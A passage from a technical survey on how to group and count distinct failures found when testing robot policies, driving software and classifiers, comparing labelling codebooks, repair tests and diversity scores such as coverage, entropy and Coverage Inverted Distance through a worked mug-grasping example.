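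Learned policies make the test much harder to apply. A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, and engineers usually repair it by retraining, which changes much or all of the network. If a failure then disappears, the new training examples may have removed it, or it may have disappeared by chance, since networks trained on the same data from different random starting points often fail in different scenarios. Ko adds that retraining a large robot model is costly and may not remove the fault.

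### Expert review with a codebook

Because repairs take a lot of work, many robot studies have people watch the failures and name a cause for each. A written *codebook* defines the labels and gives rules for choosing between them when more than one could apply. The usual rule is to label the earliest error. For example, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) labels an off-centre grasp followed by a drifting arm as a grasp error.

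Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, refine this rule for a mobile robot that performs long household tasks in simulation. They ignore any error that the robot later corrects and label the earliest one that remains unresolved and prevents success. If the robot never picks up an object, they label the failure as grasping, even if the robot also tries to put the object down. Of 81 failed episodes, they attributed 17 to planning, 21 to navigation and positioning, and 43 to manipulation. Labelling takes a lot of work because reviewers have to check the video, the planner's history and the recorded states of the robot and objects for every failure.

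A codebook is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of failures on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers label 20 failed grasps:

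| | Reviewer 2: miss | Reviewer 2: slip |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: miss** | 12 | 2 |
| **Reviewer 1: slip** | 2 | 4 |

Suppose two people label 20 robot failures as "miss" or "slip" and agree on 16, so their observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Each uses "miss" 70% of the time and "slip" 30%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and Cohen's kappa is 0.22/0.42 = 0.52. If the 16 agreements were all misses, with the same four disagreements, pₒ would still be 0.80, but pₑ would be 0.82 and kappa −0.11, because they would never agree that a failure is a slip. One label often dominates in robot failures, so kappa can be low even when the labellers agree on most of them.

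Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two reviewers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, three reviewers chose among the three broad labels and agreed unanimously on 26 of 30 sampled failures, for a kappa of 0.86. With finer labels, such as "unstable grasp" and "dropped during transport", they agreed unanimously on 24 of 30, for a kappa of 0.79. *RoboGaze* (2026), which labels errors in generated robot videos, reports its totals at the level of detail where annotators agree. It also includes labels for cases that reviewers can't judge from the images, so that they don't have to guess.

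High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Three reviewers can all identify the earliest error and still be wrong about the cause, because the rollout might still have failed if that error had been corrected.

### Taxonomies of manipulation failures

Some studies define a fixed set of failure types in advance. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran four policies on a low-cost tabletop arm. Each policy attempted four tasks 20 times, which gave 320 episodes. They used four labels:

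- **Grasp instability:** the arm fails to take hold of the object or lets it slip.
- **Repetition loop:** the arm repeats actions without making progress.
- **State mismatch:** the policy continues as though something had happened that didn't, such as carrying an object it never picked up.
- **Precision misalignment:** the arm does the right thing but not accurately enough.

They write that each failed trial gets one primary label, but their counts show otherwise:

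| Policy | Failed trials | Grasp instability | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Precision misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 8 |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 50 | 51 | 38 | 4 |
| Wall-X | 39 | 39 | 39 | 24 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 35 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

The 181 failures have 489 labels, an average of 2.7 each. In the task of packing snacks into a box, the first three labels each appear 59 times, which is also the number of failures. These labels could describe a single chain of events: the arm misses the object, continues as if it were holding it, and then retries repeatedly. A tester who counted labels would report three kinds of failure, though one repair to the grasp might remove them all. Yu and Qiu don't report an agreement statistic, so it is unclear whether other reviewers would assign the same labels.

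Even when each failure has one label, the label may describe only what went wrong, not why. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorted 424 failed attempts from 150 episodes and listed 63.0% under "grasp failed" and 22.6% under "no action attempted". The table lists these as root failure modes, but a failed grasp can have several causes that need different repairs. An episode with five failed attempts also counts as five failures.

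The conditions in which failures occur can be a better clue to their cause. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a real robot failed 14 of 22 attempts at a task with a cup, and all 14 failures happened with the objects in the same arrangement. That suggests a single cause, and moving one object at a time could test this.

### Labels proposed by language and vision models

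Models that process text and images can label failures much faster than people, but they still make mistakes on the easier question of whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on that question, using 2,197 recorded manipulation attempts. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The detectors did very well when visible movement of an object settled the question, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. They also tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. They would probably struggle to tell a slipped grasp from a missed one, because that difference also depends on contact.

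Naming the cause is harder to score. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares a model's explanations with those of experts for 100 simulated videos and 30 recordings of a real arm. It scores each pair of explanations by embedding similarity, word overlap, and whether another language model judges that they mean the same thing. The first two measures can give a wrong cause a high score, since "the gripper missed the mug" and "the gripper dropped the mug" share most of their words.

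Models can also blame the step at which a failure becomes visible. In one task in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), an AI agent repairing a robot's program kept attributing failures to the final reaching movement and changed only that part. The robot succeeded in 7% of new trials. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tries to avoid this error by having a language model propose a faulty module and then checking the proposal against the recorded timing and behaviour. This is better than blaming the first module that behaves abnormally, but an explanation that fits the records can still be wrong.

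A cautious approach is to have models propose labels and people decide. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each failure, and human reviewers checked its suggestions against the recorded states. Studies that measure agreement between reviewers should hide the model's suggestions from them, since reviewers may otherwise agree only because they saw the same suggestion.

### Symptom and mechanism in Bug2Scenario

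Automatic failure checks in driving simulators record symptoms, such as a collision. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that repeatedly alters driving scenarios to provoke failures. In 169 runs, at least one check reported a failure. These runs had 150 labels for running a red light, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for a collision and 10 for getting stuck, so many had more than one. A manual audit found 13 runs whose labels didn't match DriveFuzz's own records and marked 19 as uncertain. Up to 19% of the failed runs had doubtful symptom labels, even before any attempt to identify causes.

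Cao and colleagues distinguish a failure's symptom, such as a collision, from its mechanism, the interaction that led to it. Two collisions can arise from different interactions between road users. The same interaction can also end in a collision in one run and a near miss in another, if a small change makes it less severe. In one of their examples, the original scenario was a collision with another road user in the car's path. They gave a language model a summary of the scene and the label "collision" and asked for a variation, but the new scenario produced a red-light violation. When they also described the mechanism, the variation kept the original conflict.

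Repeating this with 30 failures and six language models produced 180 variations when the prompt described the mechanism. The checks reported a failure in 94 of them, but reviewers found clear evidence of the original mechanism in only 65. When the prompt did not describe the mechanism, the checks reported 87 failures and reviewers found clear evidence of it in 53. The difference between 65 and 53 could be due to chance (p = 0.104), but with either prompt about a third of the reported failures did not clearly keep the mechanism. When the prompt described the mechanism, the share of variations that clearly kept it was 62.5% for original failures with one symptom, 25.0% for those with two and 5.6% for those with three.

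Cao and colleagues call their description of the mechanism a root-cause pattern, but it is closer to a failure mode. "The car entered a blocked path and didn't slow down" doesn't identify which part of the software needs repair, and they write that the pattern doesn't replace debugging. Two reviewers helped judge the variations, but the study reports no agreement statistic for these judgments.

### Changing one factor or module at a time

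When a system has separate modules, a tester can look for the cause by changing one thing and rerunning the scenario. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, do this for simulated driving accidents:

1. Replay the accident in the simulator.
2. Change the scene as little as possible until the accident disappears. This identifies the trigger.
3. Compare the messages between modules in the two runs to find the first module whose behaviour differs.
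4. Restore the original scene and change that module's settings until the accident disappears again.

In one case a car stopped in the middle of a roundabout. The car braked whenever it estimated the probability of a red light or hazard at more than 0.1, and a red truck in the scene had raised the estimate to about 0.2. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop.

The search takes a lot of computing time. Apollo, one of the driving systems tested, has 1,114 settings. Restricting the search to one module excluded about 86% of them on average, and without that step the search found nothing in 12 hours. The method found a responsible setting for 10 of the 12 types of accident. Feng and colleagues attribute the other two to missing features, such as a way to avoid a car approaching from behind, so there was no setting to correct.

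Two of the ten types were caused by the same braking threshold, although one involved the truck and the other a traffic light. Raising the threshold to 0.2 fixed the truck failure, and raising it to 0.9 fixed the traffic light failure. A threshold of 0.9 should remove both, so the repair test would merge two accident types that look different. But a car that brakes only when it is 90% sure might also drive through real red lights. Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and more missions succeeded than before, but that is weak evidence about ordinary red lights elsewhere.

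Testers can also alter the messages between modules. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes, for example, briefly deleting an obstacle from the perception module's output. This can show that such an error can cause a crash. To find out whether a perception error caused a particular crash, the tester would instead replace the module's output with the true positions from the simulator. *MoDitector* (2025) uses weaker evidence, attributing a failure to a module if the module made an error at any point in the failed run. It acknowledges that the root cause is hard to determine when several modules make errors.

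None of this identifies a faulty module in a policy that is one large network. A team can still leave the network alone and add help around it. Wang and colleagues added four aids in turn and reran the same 100 episodes each time, which also tested their failure labels:

| Added aid | Failures that became successes | Label the aid was meant to fix | How many had that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions drawn from demonstration videos | 8 | Planning | 5 |
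| Memory of earlier images | 7 | Planning | 4 |
| Adjusting where the robot stands | 15 | Navigation and positioning | 11 |
| Adjusting the gripper's position | 10 | Manipulation | 9 |

The labels matched the repair in 29 of 40 cases, which is good but imperfect evidence that the labels are correct. Some of the 40 may be due to chance, because 12 successes became failures over the same four steps.

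A repair can also expose a second defect. With all four aids, 6 of the 17 planning failures and 6 of the 21 navigation failures became manipulation failures. If the team had recorded only pass or fail, it would have concluded that the aids did nothing for these 12 episodes. The repair test should therefore check whether each failed rerun fails in the same way as the original episode.

### Retraining on one group of failures

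A team can use retraining as a repair test by training on one group of failures and checking which others disappear. Researchers developed this check for image classifiers. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) estimated how many faults caused thousands of misclassified images. They described each image by 512 features from a general-purpose image network, along with its correct class and the class the model chose. They compressed these descriptions, grouped them with HDBSCAN, discarded the outliers and counted each cluster as one fault. This gave between 85 and 187 faults for each of six combinations of model and data.

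One experiment to check whether clusters matched faults used the ten largest clusters of images that each of two models had misclassified. For each cluster, the model was retrained on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. This was done five times per cluster.

| Model | Correct on held-out images from the same cluster | Correct on other clusters |
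|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The gap is strong evidence that the images in a large cluster have something in common that retraining can fix. It is weaker evidence that the number of clusters equals the number of faults. If the clustering had split one fault into two clusters, retraining on one would fix much of the other, but the average over some 180 other clusters would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the check would miss the split. The clusters also partly reflect which class the model confused with which, so adding more correctly labelled cats might fix a cluster of cats mistaken for dogs, whatever caused the confusion.

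After retraining on images from one cluster, the model also correctly classified more than a quarter of the images in other clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. Chance probably contributes too, because they had selected images that the model from one training run misclassified. Retraining without any images from the cluster would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

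Later studies have mostly adopted the method. *TEASMA* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026) use it to count faults, assuming that each cluster has one root cause. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeats the retraining check on three randomly chosen clusters per dataset and concludes that every cluster represents a unique fault, but three clusters are too few to support that.

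The same check would require many training runs for a robot policy. Testing 12 groups of failures five times each would take 60 runs, followed by reruns of every failed scenario. Training only part of the system takes less compute. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) attributes each failure to either the grasping or the planning module and uses this to direct training. In 250 real-robot trials, grasping failures fell from 161 to 19 and planning failures from 48 to 32. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of attribution from that of their other changes, and they describe even their reference labels as "not a causal oracle".

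### The mug failures by cause

In the invented mug example, suppose the team can repair parts of the arm's software separately. It makes three repairs, each on its own, and reruns all twelve failures after each one.

| Repair | A's failures that now pass (cm) | B's failures that now pass (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a post beside the shelf to the arm's map, so that its elbow no longer hits it | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 | 4.4 |
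| Tighten the grip, so that the mug no longer slips | 4.8, 5.0 | none |
| Filter out glare from the camera images | 12.0, 12.2 | 12.1, 20.0, 26.0 |
| **Root causes found** | **3** | **2** |

Counted by root cause, A has three distinct failures and B has two. Linking failures within 0.5 cm of each other gave B four and A two, because it merged failures caused by the post with those caused by the slipping grip and split those caused by glare into three groups. No other threshold on the mug's position would group the failures by cause. The threshold would have to be below 0.2 cm to separate the failures at 4.6 and 4.8 cm, which have different causes, and at least 7.8 cm to link those at 12.2 and 20.0 cm, which have the same cause. A threshold of 7.8 cm or more would put all twelve failures in one group.

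The reruns took 36 rollouts, more than the 30 that each method used for its search, and the team also had to find and make the repairs. The result would be less certain if the arm used a single learned policy. Retraining that policy on images with glare might also happen to make it hold the mug more firmly at 4.8 and 5.0 cm. The slips would then disappear along with the glare failures, the team would count them as one cause under the repair test, and A and B would tie at 2.

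## Turning groups into a score for a search method

Grouping gives each search method a list of counts, such as six failures in one group and two in another. To compare methods, a tester has to turn each list into a single number. The table shows several ways to do this for Method A (the optimiser) and Method B (random sampling) in the mug example, using the four groups that a 0.5 cm threshold gives: 4–5 cm, 12 cm, 20 cm and 26 cm.

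| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 8 | 4 |
| Cluster coverage | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance between pairs | 3.5 cm | 12.1 cm |
| Mean distance to the nearest other failure | 0.2 cm | 6.9 cm |
| Filled grid cells, 2 cm wide | 2 | 4 |
| Mean distance from a reference set (lower is better) | 4.3 cm | 0.2 cm |

B wins on everything except the raw count, but each score can mislead in its own way.

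### Cluster coverage

*Cluster coverage* is the share of the groups in which a method found at least one failure:

coverage = (number of groups with nₖ ≥ 1) / K

where nₖ is the number of the method's failures in group k, and K is the number of groups in the pooled list. Repeats add nothing. A could fail at 4.0 cm a thousand times and its coverage would stay at 2 of 4.

The denominator includes only the groups that the compared methods found, so B's 100% doesn't mean that B found every way the arm can fail. If a third method found failures at 8 and 16 cm, there would be six groups and B's coverage would drop to 67%. Coverage percentages from two studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same policy. *Dynasto* reports the number of groups instead of a percentage, and found up to 70% more groups than the methods it was compared with.

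Coverage also can't distinguish between methods that all reach every group. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared a guided search with random testing on models that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior. On the open-source models, both methods reached the maximum coverage, so only the spread of failures across groups could distinguish them. In the study's tests of picture captions, the guided search reached up to 3.6 times the coverage of random testing.

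The tester must also decide whether to merge a method's repeated runs before scoring them. Suppose there are four groups, and a method finds a different one in each of four runs. Its coverage is 25% if the tester scores each run and averages the scores, but 100% if the tester merges the runs first. The average is the coverage to expect from a single run, which is usually what someone choosing a method wants to know.

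*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) used coverage as part of its ranking of tools that test a car's language-model assistant. The organisers pooled all the tools' failures, grouped them with k-means and merged each tool's failures before counting the groups it reached. They left the raw failure count out of the ranking because they saw no objective way to normalise it, but kept the failure rate, the share of tests that fail. If two tools run the same number of tests, the failure rate ranks them in the same order as the raw count, so a tool could still gain by finding the same kind of failure repeatedly.

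### Entropy over groups

Coverage treats a group with one failure like a group with a hundred. *Entropy* measures how evenly a method's failures are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the method's failures that fall in group k, and empty groups add zero. Dividing by ln K, the highest possible value, gives a score between 0 and 1. Three quarters of A's failures are in one group and a quarter in another, so H is 0.56. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.39, gives 0.41. B has one failure in each group and scores 1.

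An entropy score can fall when a method finds more failures. If B had found ten more failures between 4 and 5 cm, its score would fall from 1 to 0.54, even though it would still have all its original failures. Leaving out failures can also raise the score. If A reported only one failure from each of its two groups, it would score 0.5 instead of 0.41.

Some testers divide by the logarithm of the number of groups the method reached, not of all K groups. A then scores 0.81, and a method that found two failures in two different groups scores 1 however many groups it missed. This version needs to be reported with a coverage figure.

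Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, show how far the two scores can diverge. Their tool searches for driving failures using a fast, crude simulator and a slow, realistic one. For each scenario, it predicts whether the two will give the same verdict and, if so, runs the fast one. They compared it with using either simulator alone and with a surrogate that predicts the outcome. To score diversity, they described each failing rollout by features such as the smallest distance to another road user and the car's top speed, clustered the failures from all four approaches together with HDBSCAN, and computed coverage and entropy. The table gives the results for an emergency-braking scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car.

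| Approach | Failures per run | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| Realistic simulator only | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Surrogate | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The surrogate has the best entropy, 91%, and the worst coverage, 11%. The entropy is probably relative to the groups it reached. The four approaches found about 3,000 failures in this scenario over six runs each, and a group needed at least three, so there were at most about 1,000 groups. With 11% of 1,000 groups, the surrogate could score no more than 68% if the divisor were ln K, and less if there were fewer groups. So the surrogate spread its 164 failures evenly over a few groups, while SimFusion reached nearly all the groups but concentrated its failures in some of them.

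SimFusion's result is clearly the more useful for finding distinct failures. SimFusion also had the highest coverage in the other two scenarios, with 100% for a car cutting in and 88% for a lane change on a highway. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues conclude that it has the highest diversity overall. That is true for coverage, but its average entropy over the three scenarios is 45%, below the 53% of the realistic simulator alone.

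Entropy can also describe all the test cases instead of only the failures. Lin and colleagues computed it this way over 10,000 test cases per method, for several values of k. Their own method, which spreads its scenarios out, scored highest on every task. This entropy measures how evenly a method searched, so a method could score high without finding any failures.

### Average distances between failures

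A tester can skip grouping and average the distances between a method's failures. The mean over all pairs of N failures is

2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over pairs i < j

For A this is 98.4 cm divided by 28 pairs, or 3.5 cm, and for B it is 72.7 cm divided by 6 pairs, or 12.1 cm. The score needs no threshold, but it depends heavily on how far away the extreme failures are. The table shows how a ninth failure would change A's score.

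| Position of A's ninth failure | Adds a new group? | Mean distance between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No ninth failure | – | 3.5 cm |
| 8.0 cm | yes | 3.5 cm |
| 12.1 cm | no | 4.0 cm |
| 30.0 cm | yes | 8.0 cm |

The failures at 8 and 30 cm each add one group, but the one at 30 cm more than doubles the score and the one at 8 cm barely changes it. Repeating the known failure at 12 cm raises the score more than finding the new one at 8 cm. A method could therefore score well by finding failures only at opposite ends of the range. Two failures at 4 cm and two at 26 cm have a mean distance of 14.7 cm, which is higher than that of B's four different failures.

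The mean distance to the nearest other failure deals with repeats better:

(1/N) · Σ min d(i, j), where the minimum is over all j ≠ i

Each of A's failures has a neighbour 0.2 cm away, so A scores 0.2 cm. B scores 6.9 cm. A far outlier still has a large effect. Including the failure at 30 cm would raise A's score from 0.2 to 2.2 cm. The score can also fall when a method finds more failures. If B found one more at 26.1 cm, its score would drop to 4.3 cm. If A reported only two of its eight failures, those at 4.0 and 12.2 cm, it would score 8.2 cm and beat B.

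Studies that compare failures or tests pair by pair have disagreed about which kind of search finds more varied ones. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) describes two such studies. Ebadi and colleagues used mean Euclidean distance and found that a genetic algorithm's failures were more varied than those of random search. Humeniuk and colleagues used Jaccard similarity and found that random search produced more varied lane-keeping tests than an evolutionary algorithm. The two studies tested different systems, so the choice of score may not be the only reason they disagree.

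### Filled grid cells

With a fixed grid, the score is the number of cells that contain at least one failure. Testers often divide it by the number of cells in the whole grid or by the number that at least one method filled. The mug's shelf has fifteen cells of 2 cm, so B's four cells are 27% of the grid but 100% of the cells that either method filled. The whole grid includes cells where the arm never fails, so no method can reach 100% of it.

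Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, used the second one to rank six tools that generate roads on which a simulated car drives out of its lane. They described each failure by four features:

- how many directions the road covers
- its sharpest curvature
- the standard deviation of the steering angle
- the car's average position in the lane

They measured these only from 30 metres before to 30 metres after the point where the car left the lane, so the uneventful part of a long road didn't affect the score. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives a grid of 10,000 cells. Each run's score was the number of cells it filled, divided by the number that all tools together filled over all runs on the same driving agent. A tool's final score was its average on BeamNG.AI plus its average on Dave-2.

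| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

Counting raw failures would have ranked the tools in the same order. Biagiola and colleagues took the similar trend in the two measures as a sign that the failures were quite diverse. It could equally mean that the grid was too fine to merge similar failures, since even the best tool had only about 43 failures per run to place in 10,000 cells.

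The scores for the separate agents support this reading once an apparent error in the published table is corrected. The table gives WOGAN 0.064 for Dave-2, where it averaged 0.4 failures, and 0.006 for BeamNG.AI, where it averaged 22.8, so the two score columns appear to be swapped. This doesn't affect the final scores. With the columns swapped back, dividing each tool's failures on Dave-2 by its score gives about 70 for all six tools, allowing for rounding. We would expect this if every failure had its own cell, because the diversity score would then be the raw count divided by a constant.

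A coarse grid has the opposite problem. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, test robot-arm policies on picking up one of seven objects. Their method trains a surrogate on the scenes it has already run and uses it to choose scenes that are likely to fail but differ from earlier ones. They report four scores:

- **Failure rate:** the share of scenes in which the policy fails.
- **Trajectory coverage:** the share of reachable object positions, divided into regions, that the scenes used.
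- **Trajectory coverage under failure:** the same share, counting only failed rollouts.
- **Failed-object coverage:** the share of the objects with at least one failure.

The table compares random testing with the best version of their method for each score, over ten runs of 200 scenes.

| Policy | Failure rate | Trajectory coverage under failure | Failed-object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% → 60.0% | 70.8% → 72.2% | 96.1% → 98.6% |
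| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% → 65.3% | 78.2% → 83.0% | 95.7% → 97.1% |
| π0 | 54.0% → 73.7% | 72.1% → 77.4% | 95.7% → 100% |

On GR00T-N1.6, the number of failures per run rose from about 71 to about 131, but the failures reached only 6% more of the regions. Random testing had left little room for improvement because all the scenes together, passes included, covered about 86% of the regions, and failures could hardly cover more than that. Failed-object coverage had even less room to improve. Random testing already reached 95.7%, which means that it missed an object only three times out of 70 (seven objects in each of ten runs).

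Kanwal and colleagues are right that their method found many more failures without narrowing the search. Their evidence that it found more kinds of failure is weaker, because the regions are defined by where the object was, not how the arm failed. A missed grasp and a slipped grasp at the same spot fall in the same region.

### Distance from a reference set of known failures

These scores don't account for failures that every compared method misses. To help detect such failures, a team can build a *reference set* of known failures independently of the methods. In the mug example, suppose the team tests every whole centimetre from 0 to 30 and the arm fails at 4, 5, 12, 20 and 26 cm. The team then measures the distance from each of these five positions to the nearest failure that each method found. A's distances are 0, 0, 0, 7.8 and 13.8 cm, with a mean of 4.3 cm. B's are 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and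 0 cm, with a mean of 0.2 cm.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati call this score the *Coverage Inverted Distance* (CID). In the form they used, it is

CID(F, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ min ‖z − x‖

where Z is the reference set, F is the set of failures that the method found, the sum runs over every z in Z, and the minimum is over every x in F. Lower is better. An exact repeat doesn't change it. In an example they give with two failing regions, a few failures in each region score 0.163, many failures in only one region score 0.237, and many in both score 0.084.

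CID is harder to game than the other scores because the reference set doesn't depend on what any method finds. But larger regions contain more reference points and so count for more, and a small region that falls between the points of the sweep doesn't count at all. One distant miss can also dominate the average, as A's misses at 20 and 26 cm do. Nabhan and colleagues had earlier used a variant that limits this effect by measuring the share of reference failures that have a found failure within a fixed distance. With a distance of 1 cm, A scores 3 of 5 and B scores 5 of 5.

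The main obstacle is the number of simulations needed. The sweep of the shelf takes 31 rollouts, more than the 30 that each method had for its search. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati tested an industrial parking system in a scenario with three parameters, which were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. They tried every combination of 25 values of each, which took 15,625 simulations. They give the computing time as about 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. A fourth parameter with 25 values would have multiplied that time by 25, to about 45 or 90 days. For larger problems, they suggest replacing the simulator with a surrogate or testing the search methods on mathematical functions whose failing regions are quick to map.

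Sorokin, Safin and Nejati used CID to compare random search with NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that optimises several scores at once. The scores were the car's distance from the pedestrian and its speed at the closest moment. NSGA-II looks for scenarios that no other scenario beats on both scores. They argue that such a search can't cover the failures well, because the best trade-offs between two scores form a curve, while the failures fill an area. This argument applies to the scenarios the search ends with, but in the experiments they counted every failure found along the way, which gives the search more credit.

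They also tested a diversified version of NSGA-II, which rewards scenarios far from those already found and replaces its worst scenarios with random ones. The other method was OMOPSO, an optimiser that moves a swarm of candidate scenarios through the search space. Each method had 2,000 simulations per run. For the parking system, the table gives the number of failures from one run and the average CID over ten runs, under the loosest and strictest definitions of failure.

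| Method | Failures, loose | CID, loose | Failures, strict | CID, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 111 | 0.438 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 137 | 0.153 | 69 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 5 | 0.451 |
| Random search | 89 | 0.073 | 10 | 0.272 |

Under the loose definition, NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search, but its coverage of the failing region, measured by CID, was about three times worse. This is strong evidence against relying on the raw count, because another failure can never make CID worse, which gives methods that find more failures an advantage.

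The second system classified handwritten digits, and the search altered images of a 5 until the classifier misread them. Random search again covered the failures better. It was significantly better in 11 of 12 comparisons, which spanned two systems, three definitions of failure for each, and two optimisers (NSGA-II and OMOPSO). Diversifying NSGA-II closed about half of the gap on average, but it never beat random search.

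The result may depend on how common the failures are. Between 18% and 27% of the digit images in the reference set failed, as did 3.6% of the parking scenarios under the loose definition. Random search finds plenty of failures at those rates. Under the strict definition, only 0.4% of the parking scenarios failed, and random search's lead over both versions of NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. If one scenario in 10,000 failed, random search would find no failures in about 82% of its runs of 2,000 scenarios, and CID is undefined for a method that finds none.

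*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) suggests that better diversification can close the gap. Its diversified search matched random sampling's average coverage of failure groups, at 78%, while finding substantially more failures. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the study measured cluster coverage on language-model applications rather than CID on a parking system.

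### Scores that need no grouping

Other scores avoid the question of duplicates by stopping at the first failure. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition that works this way. Each tool tries to violate formal requirements on simulated systems such as an automatic transmission, a line of cars and a pacemaker. It gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. The organisers report two measures:

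- the *falsification rate*, which is the number of trials in which the tool found a violation
- the mean and median number of simulations that the successful trials needed

Neither measure requires a distance or a threshold, and a tool gains nothing by repeating a failure. The organisers also rerun the reported inputs to check that they violate the requirement. But the means and medians leave out unsuccessful trials, which can make a poor tool look fast. On one synthetic benchmark, one tool succeeded in one of ten trials, after 8 simulations, and another succeeded in eight, after an average of 203.5 simulations. Dividing the total number of simulations by the number of successes is fairer. If every unsuccessful trial used all 1,500 simulations allowed, the first tool used about 13,500 simulations per success and the second about 580.

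The organisers declared no winner, since no tool had a definitive advantage and some had not attempted every requirement.

Time to the first failure is a useful score for a team that repairs each failure before searching again. But it doesn't measure how well a method finds other kinds of failure, and a method that finds the first one quickly may be poor at finding the rest. On the parking system, NSGA-II found its first failure at iteration 1.5 on average under the loose definition and random search at iteration 5, but random search covered the failures better. Bartlett and colleagues therefore report the time to the first failure along with the number of groups reached and the entropy.

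Part-X, an entry in the ARCH competition, also estimates what share of the possible inputs violate a requirement. For a limit on engine speed, its 95% bounds on that share were 9.5% and 18%. Like any failure rate, this share doesn't show whether there is one kind of failure or several. The bounds can also miss small regions of violating inputs. For a requirement that the transmission stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, Part-X found a violation in all ten trials of one version of the benchmark, yet both bounds were zero.

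## Testing a counting rule against known bugs

Mistakes in grouping failures affect every score based on those groups. Testers can check for these mistakes by applying the counting rule to failures whose root causes they already know. A rule makes a *splitting error* when it puts two failures with the same root cause in different groups, and a *merging error* when it puts failures with different root causes in one group. Splitting inflates the count, mostly for methods that keep finding similar failures. Merging hides defects, especially rare ones.

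### Scoring the groups pair by pair

In the mug example, the team's repairs revealed three root causes behind the twelve failures. The post caused five, the slipping grip two and the glare five. Twelve failures make 66 pairs, and 21 of those pairs share a cause (10 + 1 + 10). The tester can then compare these pairs with the pairs that a rule groups together:

- **Precision** is the share of the grouped pairs that really share a cause. Merging lowers it.
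- **Recall** is the share of the pairs with a common cause that the rule groups together. Splitting lowers it.
- The **adjusted Rand index** combines both and corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect groups and about 0 for random ones.

If the rule groups G pairs, T pairs share a cause, C pairs do both, and there are N pairs in all, then

adjusted Rand index = (C − GT/N) / ((G + T)/2 − GT/N)

The table applies this to single linkage.

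| Threshold (cm) | Groups | Pairs grouped | Of these, same cause | Precision | Recall | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 46 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 66 | 21 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

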